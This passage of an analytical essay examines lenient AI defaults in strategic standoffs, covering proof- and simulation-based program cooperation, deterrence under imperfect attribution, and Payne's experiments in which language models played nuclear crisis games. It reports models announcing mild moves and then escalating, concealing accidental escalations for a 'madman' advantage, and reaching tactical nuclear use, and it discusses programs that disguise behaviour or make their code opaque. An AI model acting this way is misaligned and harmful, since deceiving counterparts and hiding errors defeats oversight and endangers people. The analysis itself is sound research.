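The limit reaches zero at an error rate of 20%. The 12% row matches the error rate of the best language model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested on reading strategies. Leniency still helps a great deal at the lower error rates. If ε were close to zero, any steady error rate would eventually leave two copies cooperating only half the time and averaging 2.25, like two tit-for-tat players.

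Errors therefore make leniency more necessary, but they also reduce how lenient a program can be without giving others a reason to defect. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds the same pattern in repeated games in which players take turns. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, and each move goes wrong with probability m. A cooperative rule that leaves the other player no reason to defect can then forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/[(1 − 2m)b]. Once m reaches half of 1 − c/b, no such rule exists. When b is three times c, the limit falls from 67% without errors to 44% when one move in five goes wrong, and to zero when one in three does.

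A designer who wants to allow more leniency should therefore improve the predictions first. Raising ε without limit would be the worst response to poor predictions, although a simple reading of the lenient default might suggest it.

Simulation also becomes harder with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. The number of simulations grows without end unless ε is at least one half, which is higher than the one third that was safe with two players. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, so the nested simulations stop together. To use this method, rival states would have to agree on a source of random numbers that none of them could manipulate.

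### Rules that look for proof

A program can also try to prove what its counterpart will do. The strict program described earlier cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the lenient one defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two strict programs cooperate with each other if their searches are long enough, and two lenient ones defect. The strict programs' cooperation may seem surprising, since each must first prove that the other will cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what two strict programs would do, around 95% expected defection.

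The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proofs. If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. This is surprising because the premise is only that a proof would guarantee the statement's truth.

If the statement "both strict programs will cooperate" had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This implication follows from the programs' code and can be proved within the formal system. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

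The argument avoids the apparent regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Critch and colleagues reason that verifying the sentence would let the programs verify their own cooperation, which would cause them to cooperate. That is what the sentence states, so it is true. Writing out this reasoning formally proves the sentence, and therefore proves that the programs will cooperate. The programs have limited time, so Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that applies to proofs of limited length.

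The same reasoning leads two lenient programs to defect against each other. Take the statement "both lenient programs will defect". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and defect, which would make the statement true. So it does have a proof, and both defect. With a very short search they would miss the proof and cooperate, but only because neither had fully analyzed the other. Better analysis would therefore cause the conflict that leniency was meant to prevent. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions in this position could turn on each other as soon as they became transparent enough.

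The result holds even when cooperation is not certain. Critch and colleagues consider a strict program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When q is at least one half and two copies of the program search for long enough, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

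The lenient program fails against its copy because it searches only for a proof that its opponent will defect. One possible repair, based on Löb's theorem, is to have it first search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Otherwise it searches, as before, for a proof that the opponent will defect, and defects if it finds one. It cooperates by default only if both searches fail. With long enough searches, the repaired program cooperates with its copy and with the strict program, because a proof that both will cooperate would again lead both to cooperate.

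Without this repair, the strict program exploits the lenient one. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, which turns each program into the other. A proof about one becomes an equally long proof about the other, so their two proof searches must either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the strict program would have proved that the lenient one cooperates when it actually defects, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program follows its default. The lenient program cooperates, and the strict one defects because it could not prove that the lenient one would cooperate.

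Cooperation by default can be hard to prove because it depends on a search failing. Duclaux and colleagues show that a program cannot always prove, within a given length limit, that another search with the same limit will fail. In their example, a program cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. Its check for that opponent fails against the strict program, so it cooperates. But whether the strict program can prove that it will cooperate, within the strict program's own limit, depends on an unsolved problem in logic. An owner might therefore adopt a lenient default and get no cooperation in return.

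If owners exchanged proofs in advance along with the code, their systems would only have to check them, which would save time. Critch and colleagues note that the programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they happened to check the right proof first, whereas a blind search takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

A program that is too lenient can also lose the cooperation of stricter programs. Oesterheld shows that his simulating program cooperates with the strict program and with several other proof-based designs. One of these, PrudentBot, also requires proof that its opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects, so that it doesn't reward programs that cooperate with anyone. If PrudentBot requires a probability of at least 90%, it defects against a simulating program with ε above 10%. This 10% limit is well below the limit of one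 third, which is based only on a counterpart's incentive to exploit the program.

### Hidden behaviour and deliberately opaque code

The work of Duclaux and colleagues on partial transparency includes a one-sided version of their result on undetectable deviations, described earlier. Suppose just one player can always substitute a program that looks the same but acts differently. In any stable outcome without randomising, that player's action must be its best reply to the other's action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that player therefore defects, and the other does best to defect too, no matter how open its own program is.

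To prevent this, inspection only needs to distinguish programs that would act differently. But better inspection does not guarantee cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual defection remains stable at every level of transparency, because two programs that always defect give each other no reason to change.

A counterpart might also show its real code but deliberately make it hard to analyse, which works very well against the original lenient program. If that program's search stops at a million characters, an attacker needs only to make the shortest proof of its own defection longer than that, for example by making the attack depend on the result of a long calculation. The attacker then gets 5 points and the lenient program gets 0. A designer could limit the damage by cooperating with unreadable programs only with probability g. An unreadable attacker would then average 1 + 4g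 points, so at these payoffs hiding is no better than open cooperation as long as g is at most one half. But the designer's system would then defect at least half the time against honest programs that were merely complicated. The strict program avoids the risk by never rewarding code it cannot analyse, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation still works on such systems in principle, and an attacker would have to respond by making its code too slow to run in time or by detecting that it was in a simulation. Requiring each side, before any standoff begins, to submit code that the other can analyse would be a better safeguard than trying to judge afterwards whether the confusion was deliberate.

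### What does not carry over to a standoff

Leniency may be less safe in a standoff than in a repeated game, because there may be no next round in which to retaliate. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the difference if w is the probability that the victim of a strike can still retaliate. At the usual payoffs, if a strike has more than a one in three chance of disarming the victim, the formula allows no generosity. Oesterheld's program does not need a later round because it responds to a simulated defection before the real one happens. But if the simulation is wrong, the program may have no later round in which to correct the mistake.

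Molander's bound also limits the counterpart's temptation to defect, but it doesn't limit how much the lenient side can lose. Suppose that a system that cooperates with an attacker loses 1,000 points, so that S is −1,000 instead of 0. The safe level of generosity then rises from one third to one half, because the game is symmetric and a counterpart that defected once would risk the same loss when it tried to return to cooperation. This would give a rational counterpart even less reason to defect. But if it attacked anyway, through error or malice, a system that forgave half of all attacks would lose an average of about 500 points per attack.

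A rule that does well on average can carry the same danger. Suppose a lenient rule gains half a point in most encounters but loses 1,000 points once in every 10,000. The rare loss lowers the average by only a tenth of a point per encounter, so the rule still comes out well ahead. Over 10,000 encounters, however, the chance of at least one such loss is 63%, and an owner that could not survive it would never collect the later gains included in the average. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, players started with 50 units, worth about $1.70, and nobody ever fell below 19, so the experiment can show how people handle errors that don't ruin them.

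The bounds are too strict in one respect, because they assume that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. In a Stag Hunt, a player does not gain this way, so a counterpart with no fear of attack has no reason to exploit leniency, and the limit on generosity disappears. But an outsider may not be able to tell which kind of game is being played. An owner can read a rival's code and still not know whether the rival's government would gain from a successful first strike.

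## Models of deterrence when attacks are hard to identify

A lenient default is hardest to justify when a rival would gain from a successful first strike. The threshold A/(A + B) gives the right response when the probability of attack is fixed, but rivals choose whether to attack, and a rival that knows a system will hold back has less reason to fear retaliation.

The earlier detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of peaceful encounters. While attacks are rare, most of its alarms are false, and a system that can survive a first blow is better off ignoring them. But if rivals learn this and begin to attack in one encounter in ten, most alarms become real and ignoring them becomes a mistake. Striking after every alarm would also fail, because attacks would become rare again and nearly all the strikes would hit peaceful counterparts. The system needs a rule that still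 works after its rivals have adjusted to it.

### Spirals and failures of deterrence

*War and Misperception* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes two opposite ways that misjudging a rival can lead to war. In the first, which Jervis calls the World War II model, deterrence fails when an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because it takes their offers of compromise for weakness. In the second, a spiral that he associates with World War I, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility, and each one's threats confirm the other's fears. Firmness can stop an aggressor but makes a spiral worse. Conciliation can calm a spiral, though it may tempt an aggressor.

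Jervis argues that people who disagree about these models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants. What the states want also determines whether a standoff is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leniency reassures a rival in a Stag Hunt, but only the prospect of punishment restrains one in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Historical cases do not always fit neatly into one of the two models. Jervis thinks that war with Hitler would have come even if each side had understood the other, though Britain and France would have fought earlier and on better terms. Rising tension also does not prove that there is a spiral. The United States and Japan exchanged ever stronger threats in the 1930s, but these largely revealed a real conflict over China.

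Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Peaceful leaders tend to assume that others know they are peaceful. In 1950, as American troops approached the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would enter the Korean War, because he believed China knew the troops were no threat. When China intervened, American leaders blamed its unremitting hostility. This bias gives some support to leniency, but Jervis cautions that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and that a state's intentions may stay unclear even when all its records are open. AI systems may also have different biases from statesmen.

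Mutual inspection may not reveal what a rival wants. Jervis suggests that reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most suspicious members of Disraeli's cabinet. But a government that expected its rival to read its telegrams could write them to deceive, and code that a rival chooses to show could be deceptive too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that defenders could inspect a captured attacking system to learn how it would respond to them, but that this would be of little value if the attacker could update it.

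Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the diagnosis behind them is wrong. Such a policy would combine a credible willingness to fight with reassurance, though he admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

### How often a system has to strike back

One way to combine the two is to retaliate after only some alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose that an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 100 if its victim strikes back. The victim uses the detector described above and retaliates after each alarm with probability r.

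False alarms expose the attacker to some risk of retaliation even if it stays peaceful, so only the increase in that risk from attacking should deter it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows this in a more general model. In the simpler model here, an attack raises the risk from 0.01r to 0.99r, for an average loss of 98r. This loss outweighs the gain of 10 from attacking if r is above 10.2%.

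The system can therefore deter an attack by striking back after only 11% of alarms. If it answered every alarm, it would wrongly retaliate in one of every 100 peaceful encounters. At 11%, that falls to about one in 900. The table shows how the result changes with the attacker's gain and ability to disguise an attack.

| Attacker's gain | Share of attacks detected | Lowest rate of retaliation that deters | Wrongful retaliation at that rate |
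|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 10.2% | 1 in 980 |
| 10 | 50% | 20.4% | 1 in 490 |
| 10 | 20% | 52.6% | 1 in 190 |
| 10 | 5% | None | – |
| 50 | 99% | 51.0% | 1 in 196 |
| More than 98 | 99% | None | – |

If disguise cuts detection to 5%, attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by at most four percentage points. Its expected loss is then at most 4, less than the 10 it gains, so even certain retaliation after every alarm would not deter it. Retaliation also cannot deter an attacker that gains more than 98, because the expected loss from the extra risk never exceeds 98.

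A disarming attack works much like a disguised one. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate in nine cases out of ten, the attacker's risk rises by at most 8.9 points, and the attacker benefits from attacking. Partial retaliation therefore depends on a second-strike capability, as Soviet restraint did.

The system also needs a rough idea of what its rival stands to gain. A rate of 11% deters only rivals that would gain less than about 10.8. An unsure owner could double the rate to 22%, which would deter rivals that would gain up to about 21.6 and still cause wrongful retaliation in only one peaceful encounter in 450. *Deterrence and Perception* points out that deterrence can also fail if the two sides disagree about how harmful or how likely the threatened punishment would be. Publishing the rate helps them agree on the likelihood, but a rival may still care little about a loss that the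 defender considers terrible.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to coalitions that vote on whether to retaliate. Correctly identifying attacks makes deterrence credible, while false positives risk escalation. Across many scenarios, a four-member coalition using majority rule retaliated with an average probability of about 0.92, so an adversary would attack only if the benefit exceeded about 11.5 times the cost. A much lower probability of retaliation would deter the attacker in the paper's illustration, so the coalition could require a larger majority and retaliate by mistake less often. But the average excludes a scenario in which members could barely tell attacks from false alarms, and a lenient default matters most in that situation.

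### Keeping the promise to retaliate

When a random rule deters every attack, every alarm is false. An owner who realized this after an alarm would want to cancel the strike. A rival that expected the owner to cancel would no longer be deterred, so the rule works only if the owner can credibly commit to it in advance.

Mutual inspection may provide that commitment. A rival could read the rate in the system's code and verify that the owner cannot change it, but could not predict the outcome of each random draw. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which could be disastrous if a nuclear warning system gave a false positive. In the illustration, the system would still attack an innocent counterpart in about 11 of every 10,000 peaceful encounters. That error rate may be tolerable if retaliation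 means disabling a server for a day, but not if it could start a nuclear war.

The ability to commit also helps aggressors. For example, a hacker can demand a larger ransom if victims are sure that payment will restore their data. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

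### When there are several suspects

The illustration assumes that the victim knows whom to blame, but victims of cyberattacks often don't. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, at most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It gains from punishing the attacker but loses from punishing an innocent party, so it retaliates only if it is confident enough that a suspect is guilty.

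The defender can make three kinds of error, and Baliga and colleagues give examples of each. The Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm in 2018 when it reported what looked like a Russian attempt to enter its voter database, because Michigan's Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate one. Iran missed a real attack for more than a year, blaming the damage that the Stuxnet worm did to its centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. The United States misidentified an attacker in 1998 when it blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

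An attacker can escape retaliation when its attacks might be the work of another. Suppose that two rivals' attacks leave identical traces, and that the defender retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who is guilty. If one rival attacks four times as often as the other, the defender is 80% sure that any given attack came from the more active rival and retaliates against it. The less active rival goes unpunished and can attack more. If it doubles its attacks, the defender's confidence that the more active rival is guilty falls to 67%, so neither rival faces retaliation.

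Leniency toward one rival can therefore weaken deterrence against others. An owner might offer a lenient default only to rivals that open their code to inspection. If one of these rivals exploited the leniency by attacking more often, it would become a more likely suspect after every ambiguous attack. Rivals that had never agreed to inspection could then hide their own attacks more easily.

### When better detection backfires

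Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers become harder to identify. In a hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each rival's attacks. An attack that looks Israeli is 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi, so Iran retaliates after either. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

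Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident who launched an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in that signal below 75% too. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

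More precise evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the United States sometimes sees what appear to be attacks from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of its attacks. When they do not find it, the United States is more inclined to suspect a false alarm and retaliates less often. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities.

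These examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is. A secret improvement could not hurt the defender, but a rival that could inspect the defender's system might know exactly which evidence would convince that system. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that, in some games, a defender is worse off with an AI adviser that learns the facts and is free to reveal them than with no adviser. Committing the adviser in advance to reveal nothing would avoid the loss, but without that commitment it cannot credibly stay silent.

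Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model of Baliga and colleagues. Reducing false alarms makes the remaining alarms more convincing and widens the gap between an attacker's risk and a peaceful party's. Catching more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the newly caught attackers. Designers who want to make a lenient system safer should therefore look first for ways to reduce false alarms.

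### Firm after clear signals, lenient after ambiguous ones

The most useful finding for lenient defaults is Baliga and colleagues' proof that every possible attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often, when the defender can commit to a policy in advance. The best policy is more aggressive after some signals but may be less aggressive after others.

They illustrate this with one attacker and two warning signals, one weak and one strong. A defender that cannot commit retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity, even when it has little to gain. With commitment, the defender does best to retaliate three quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one, which deters the attacker whenever its gain is small. The weak signal is as common in peacetime as after an attack, so it adds no evidence either way. Because commitment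 makes attacks rarer, the chance that a weak signal reflects a real attack falls from 50% to 25%, which makes retaliating after it less worthwhile.

This result partly answers the objection about deterrence. In peaceful encounters, the chance of wrongful retaliation falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the attacker also strikes less often. A system that ignored weak signals and answered strong ones firmly would therefore do better on both counts than one that responded moderately to everything. Baliga and colleagues show that, for comparable signals, commitment favours relying on the more informative one, but they do not prove that the best policy always takes this form.

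*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by the same three authors, recommends such a policy to the United States. In its hypothetical example, Iranian hackers steal plans for a fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and disables Chinese military networks. China retaliates by causing blackouts around Washington that kill several people, and an American missile strike then kills two dozen Chinese programmers. More patience after the ambiguous theft could have prevented this escalation. The essay also recommends aiming retaliation at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to punishment. Deterring them leaves fewer other suspects when anyone else attacks.

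Responding mildly to ambiguous attacks can also backfire. In the model, adding a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, while adding a weaker one may undermine it because the defender may be tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. An AI system's owner could avoid this by committing to mild measures only where the system would otherwise do nothing. The finding about destructive weapons is a poor guide to nuclear policy, because the model leaves out the danger of making their first use seem normal.

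The model applies less well to a standoff because its defender always survives the attack and chooses its response afterwards, whereas a system in a standoff may have to judge whether an attack is about to happen. Waiting is much less risky for the defender in the model than for a system that could lose everything before it received a strong signal.

### Manufactured ambiguity

A policy of forgiving ambiguous attacks gives attackers a reason to make their attacks ambiguous. In the example with weak and strong signals, the attacker cannot choose which signal it leaves. If it could make every attack produce a weak signal, the defender's best policy would never punish it.

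Baliga and colleagues also study a separate version of the model, in which the defender cannot commit and one attacker can imitate others in a false-flag attack. Other things equal, this attacker prefers to imitate parties that are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was convenient to blame because of its earlier attacks, including one on Sony Pictures.

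False flags can undermine a policy of responding firmly to clear signals and leniently to ambiguous ones. An attacker can blur its own traces to benefit from the leniency, or forge clear traces that point to an innocent party, which then faces the firm response. Openness could make forgery easier, because a system whose code rivals can read may be easy to recognise and copy, two of the qualities that make a party attractive to imitate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* says that attribution may become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or if AI can imitate another attacker's style. It also says that AI may help investigators by analysing large amounts of evidence.

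One defence is to retaliate after some ambiguous signals. Suppose a disguised attack produces an ambiguous signal 60% of the time and otherwise goes unnoticed, while 5% of peaceful encounters produce the same signal. If the attacker still gains 10 from attacking and loses 100 when the defender retaliates, retaliating after a little over 18% of ambiguous signals is enough to deter it. But the defender then retaliates wrongly in about one peaceful encounter in 110, about eight times as often as with the clear alarms in the earlier illustration. Retaliation can deter attacks only if ambiguous signals are more common after attacks than in peacetime.

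The owner can also make attacks harder to disguise. Requiring each side to submit code that the other can analyse, the earlier safeguard against opaque code, would help, as would independent records of each system's actions. Without such measures, never responding to ambiguous attacks is safe only against rivals that cannot disguise their attacks.

### Weapons that increase the fear of attack

Firmness has its own drawback when it depends on more powerful weapons. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008; final version 2010) distinguishes two motives for attack. The predatory motive depends on how much more a side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent than by keeping the peace. The pre-emptive motive depends on how much worse it is to be surprised than to attack at the same time as the opponent.

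If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, only the predatory motive determines whether they can keep the peace. More weapons then always help preserve it, because they make war worse even for the side that starts it. The result changes if each side has a slightly different estimate of the value of peace. A side whose estimate is close to the point where it would attack cannot be sure the other won't attack, so the pre-emptive motive matters too, even when the estimates are extremely accurate.

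With equal arsenals, peace survives only if a side loses more by attacking a peaceful opponent than it gains by attacking at the same time as its opponent instead of being surprised. In the earlier Stag Hunt formula, this means the highest chance of attack at which a side should still hold back must be above 50%. The invented payoffs below show how this condition can fail at an intermediate level of weapons when lasting peace is worth 100.

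| Weapons | Attack first | Both attack | Be surprised | Highest tolerable chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 80 | 50 | 40 | 67% |
| Intermediate | 70 | 40 | 0 | 43% |
| Very destructive | −90 | −95 | −100 | 97% |

Moderately destructive weapons reduce the reward for attacking first, but they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more, so fear can lead to war. Very destructive weapons restore peace because striking first brings little advantage. Chassang and Padro i Miquel give nuclear weapons as an example of this and semi-automatic guns as weapons that may destabilise. Cyber weapons that could blind a rival's satellites without destroying much else might resemble moderately destructive weapons.

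This partly answers the claim that leniency invites attack. In all three rows, each side prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. If such a rival could verify that a system would not strike on weak evidence, it would think an attack less likely and have less reason to pre-empt one. In the intermediate case, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of an attack below 43%. But reassurance does not weaken a predatory motive. If attacking first were worth 120, the rival would attack no matter how peaceful the system was.

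Making a surprise attack less damaging to its victim can also help. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that even a delayed peacekeeping intervention may prevent war by reducing the fear of a surprise attack, although it also spares an attacker some of the punishment of a long conflict. A comparable measure for the satellite systems might be an international promise to replace disabled satellites. Unequal strength may also help. When one side is much stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain from launching one, but the weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter predation.

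### The credibility of automated threats

Owners may avoid lenient systems if rigid ones make their threats more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tests whether people find a nuclear threat more credible when a computer would carry it out. A leader might back down at the last moment, but a computer takes the consequences of nuclear war into account only if its programmers design it to.

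Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. In two others, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. Putin keeps the final decision in one of these, and an AI system launches automatically in the other. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked despite the warning, and said whether they would support such an attack.

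The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. Everyone saw the vague warning and about half saw each explicit threat. After the vague warning, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by a further 12.3 percentage points and the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. After the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control.

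A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

Results were weaker among 117 members of the British Parliament, who saw all three versions in October 2024. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin kept control and 39.1% with automation, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

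Governments may therefore have some incentive to automate threats, though the evidence is weakest among the people who would influence the decision. Survey answers may also differ from choices in a real crisis. The threat in the experiment protected an invasion, so the results apply more to coercion than to deterring an attack on one's own territory. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, which they consider very dangerous.

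The experiments did not include an automated system that waited for strong evidence. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand was closer to this design. Once switched on, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker only if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership. Automation can thus make retaliation more certain after a confirmed attack without making a system quick to act on a doubtful alarm. This works only if the system and its means of retaliation survive long enough to confirm the attack.

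## How current AI systems behave in simulated standoffs

Unlike Dead Hand, which followed a fixed procedure, a language model in charge of a response would have to judge each alarm. Experiments with simulated crises suggest that today's models can be too quick to fight and too easy to exploit. In the most detailed experiment, the same model showed both faults, depending on whether the game had a deadline.

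### A nuclear crisis between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had larger conventional forces. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

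On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. Returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000.

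In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The true share may be slightly lower, because two of the options above 450 are only threats to attack. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was returning to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. In Payne's appendix, the rival de-escalated after four of the 28 moves at 450 or above that left it another turn, or 14%. The main text gives the rate as 18%.

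### Accidents that looked like attacks

The closest test of accidental conflict was a random fault in the simulation. Whenever a model chose a move at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. The chance was greatest when the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the side whose move was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident.

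There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games, or about one every seven turns. The simulation prompted the affected models to consider telling their rivals about the accident, but none did so, although they could have used their public statements. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it now had a "madman" window, because its rival might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. An admission might not have helped much, because, like assurances over a hotline, it would have been hard to trust.

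Rival models interpreted accidental escalations as deliberate. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 concluded that the other side had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. The evidence for this misreading is a few quotations, with no count of how often rivals retaliated after accidents compared with deliberate escalations.

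The suspicion was also partly reasonable. Payne's figures imply that the models went at least 50 points beyond their announced moves about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among those cases, more than half of the cases were deliberate. A rival that saw one such move therefore had some reason to suspect intent but could not be sure of it. Mutual inspection would have resolved the doubt if it had given each side a reliable record of the move the other chose.

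Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. In one game GPT-5.2 chose to issue a final warning, and in another it chose a series of smaller nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A simulated accident turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out attack, but both of its choices were close enough to one for an accident to cause it. A lenient default would therefore need to keep a system well below the level of escalation it must not reach.

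One scenario also began with something close to a false alarm. Players received a warning that the other side was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours, although neither side had yet made a move. Playing against Gemini, Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could trigger the exchange it was trying to prevent. Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini then de-escalated, and Claude gradually gained the upper hand and won. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini treated the same warning as a reason to hurry and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. These are single games, but Claude opened as a lenient default would require and still won.

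### Restraint that rivals exploited

GPT-5.2 was much easier to exploit when there was no deadline. It usually announced a mild move and then made one. Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and they beat it in all four games. But when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, both sides showed the same restraint, and the game lasted the full 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling.

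The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Average error in forecasting the rival's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 6 points too high |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 55 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 43 points too low |

Gemini's forecasts leaned towards false alarms and GPT-5.2's towards missed attacks. About 11% of GPT-5.2's forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

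GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in every game with a deadline. In one of these games, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then struck and won. Its earlier restraint made such attacks harder to foresee. In another game, shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked, Gemini decided that its rival's nuclear warnings were a bluff. The games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Still, restraint that gives way under pressure may be worse than no restraint, because rivals come to rely on it.

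Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which mostly treated each other's signals as credible, made nuclear moves by the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 treated each other as equally credible but stayed at peace for 40 turns. A more likely explanation is that accurate beliefs about a rival help only when the rival's actual intentions are reassuring. The same would apply to beliefs formed by reading the rival's code.

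An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) found similar differences across nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which Payne says was catastrophic for them in hostile populations. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Claude adapted more flexibly. These models were from an earlier generation, so each company's models may keep a style from one version to the next. If so, a rival could guess how lenient a system is from who made it, without reading any code.

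### What the games rewarded

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think commentators have drawn the wrong lessons from Payne's experiment. Wargames exist to study human judgement, so treating a game between language models as a wargame is a "category error". Such a game provides evidence about the models and very little about how human leaders would behave. This is a fair warning to military planners, but it does not weaken the experiment as evidence about AI systems.

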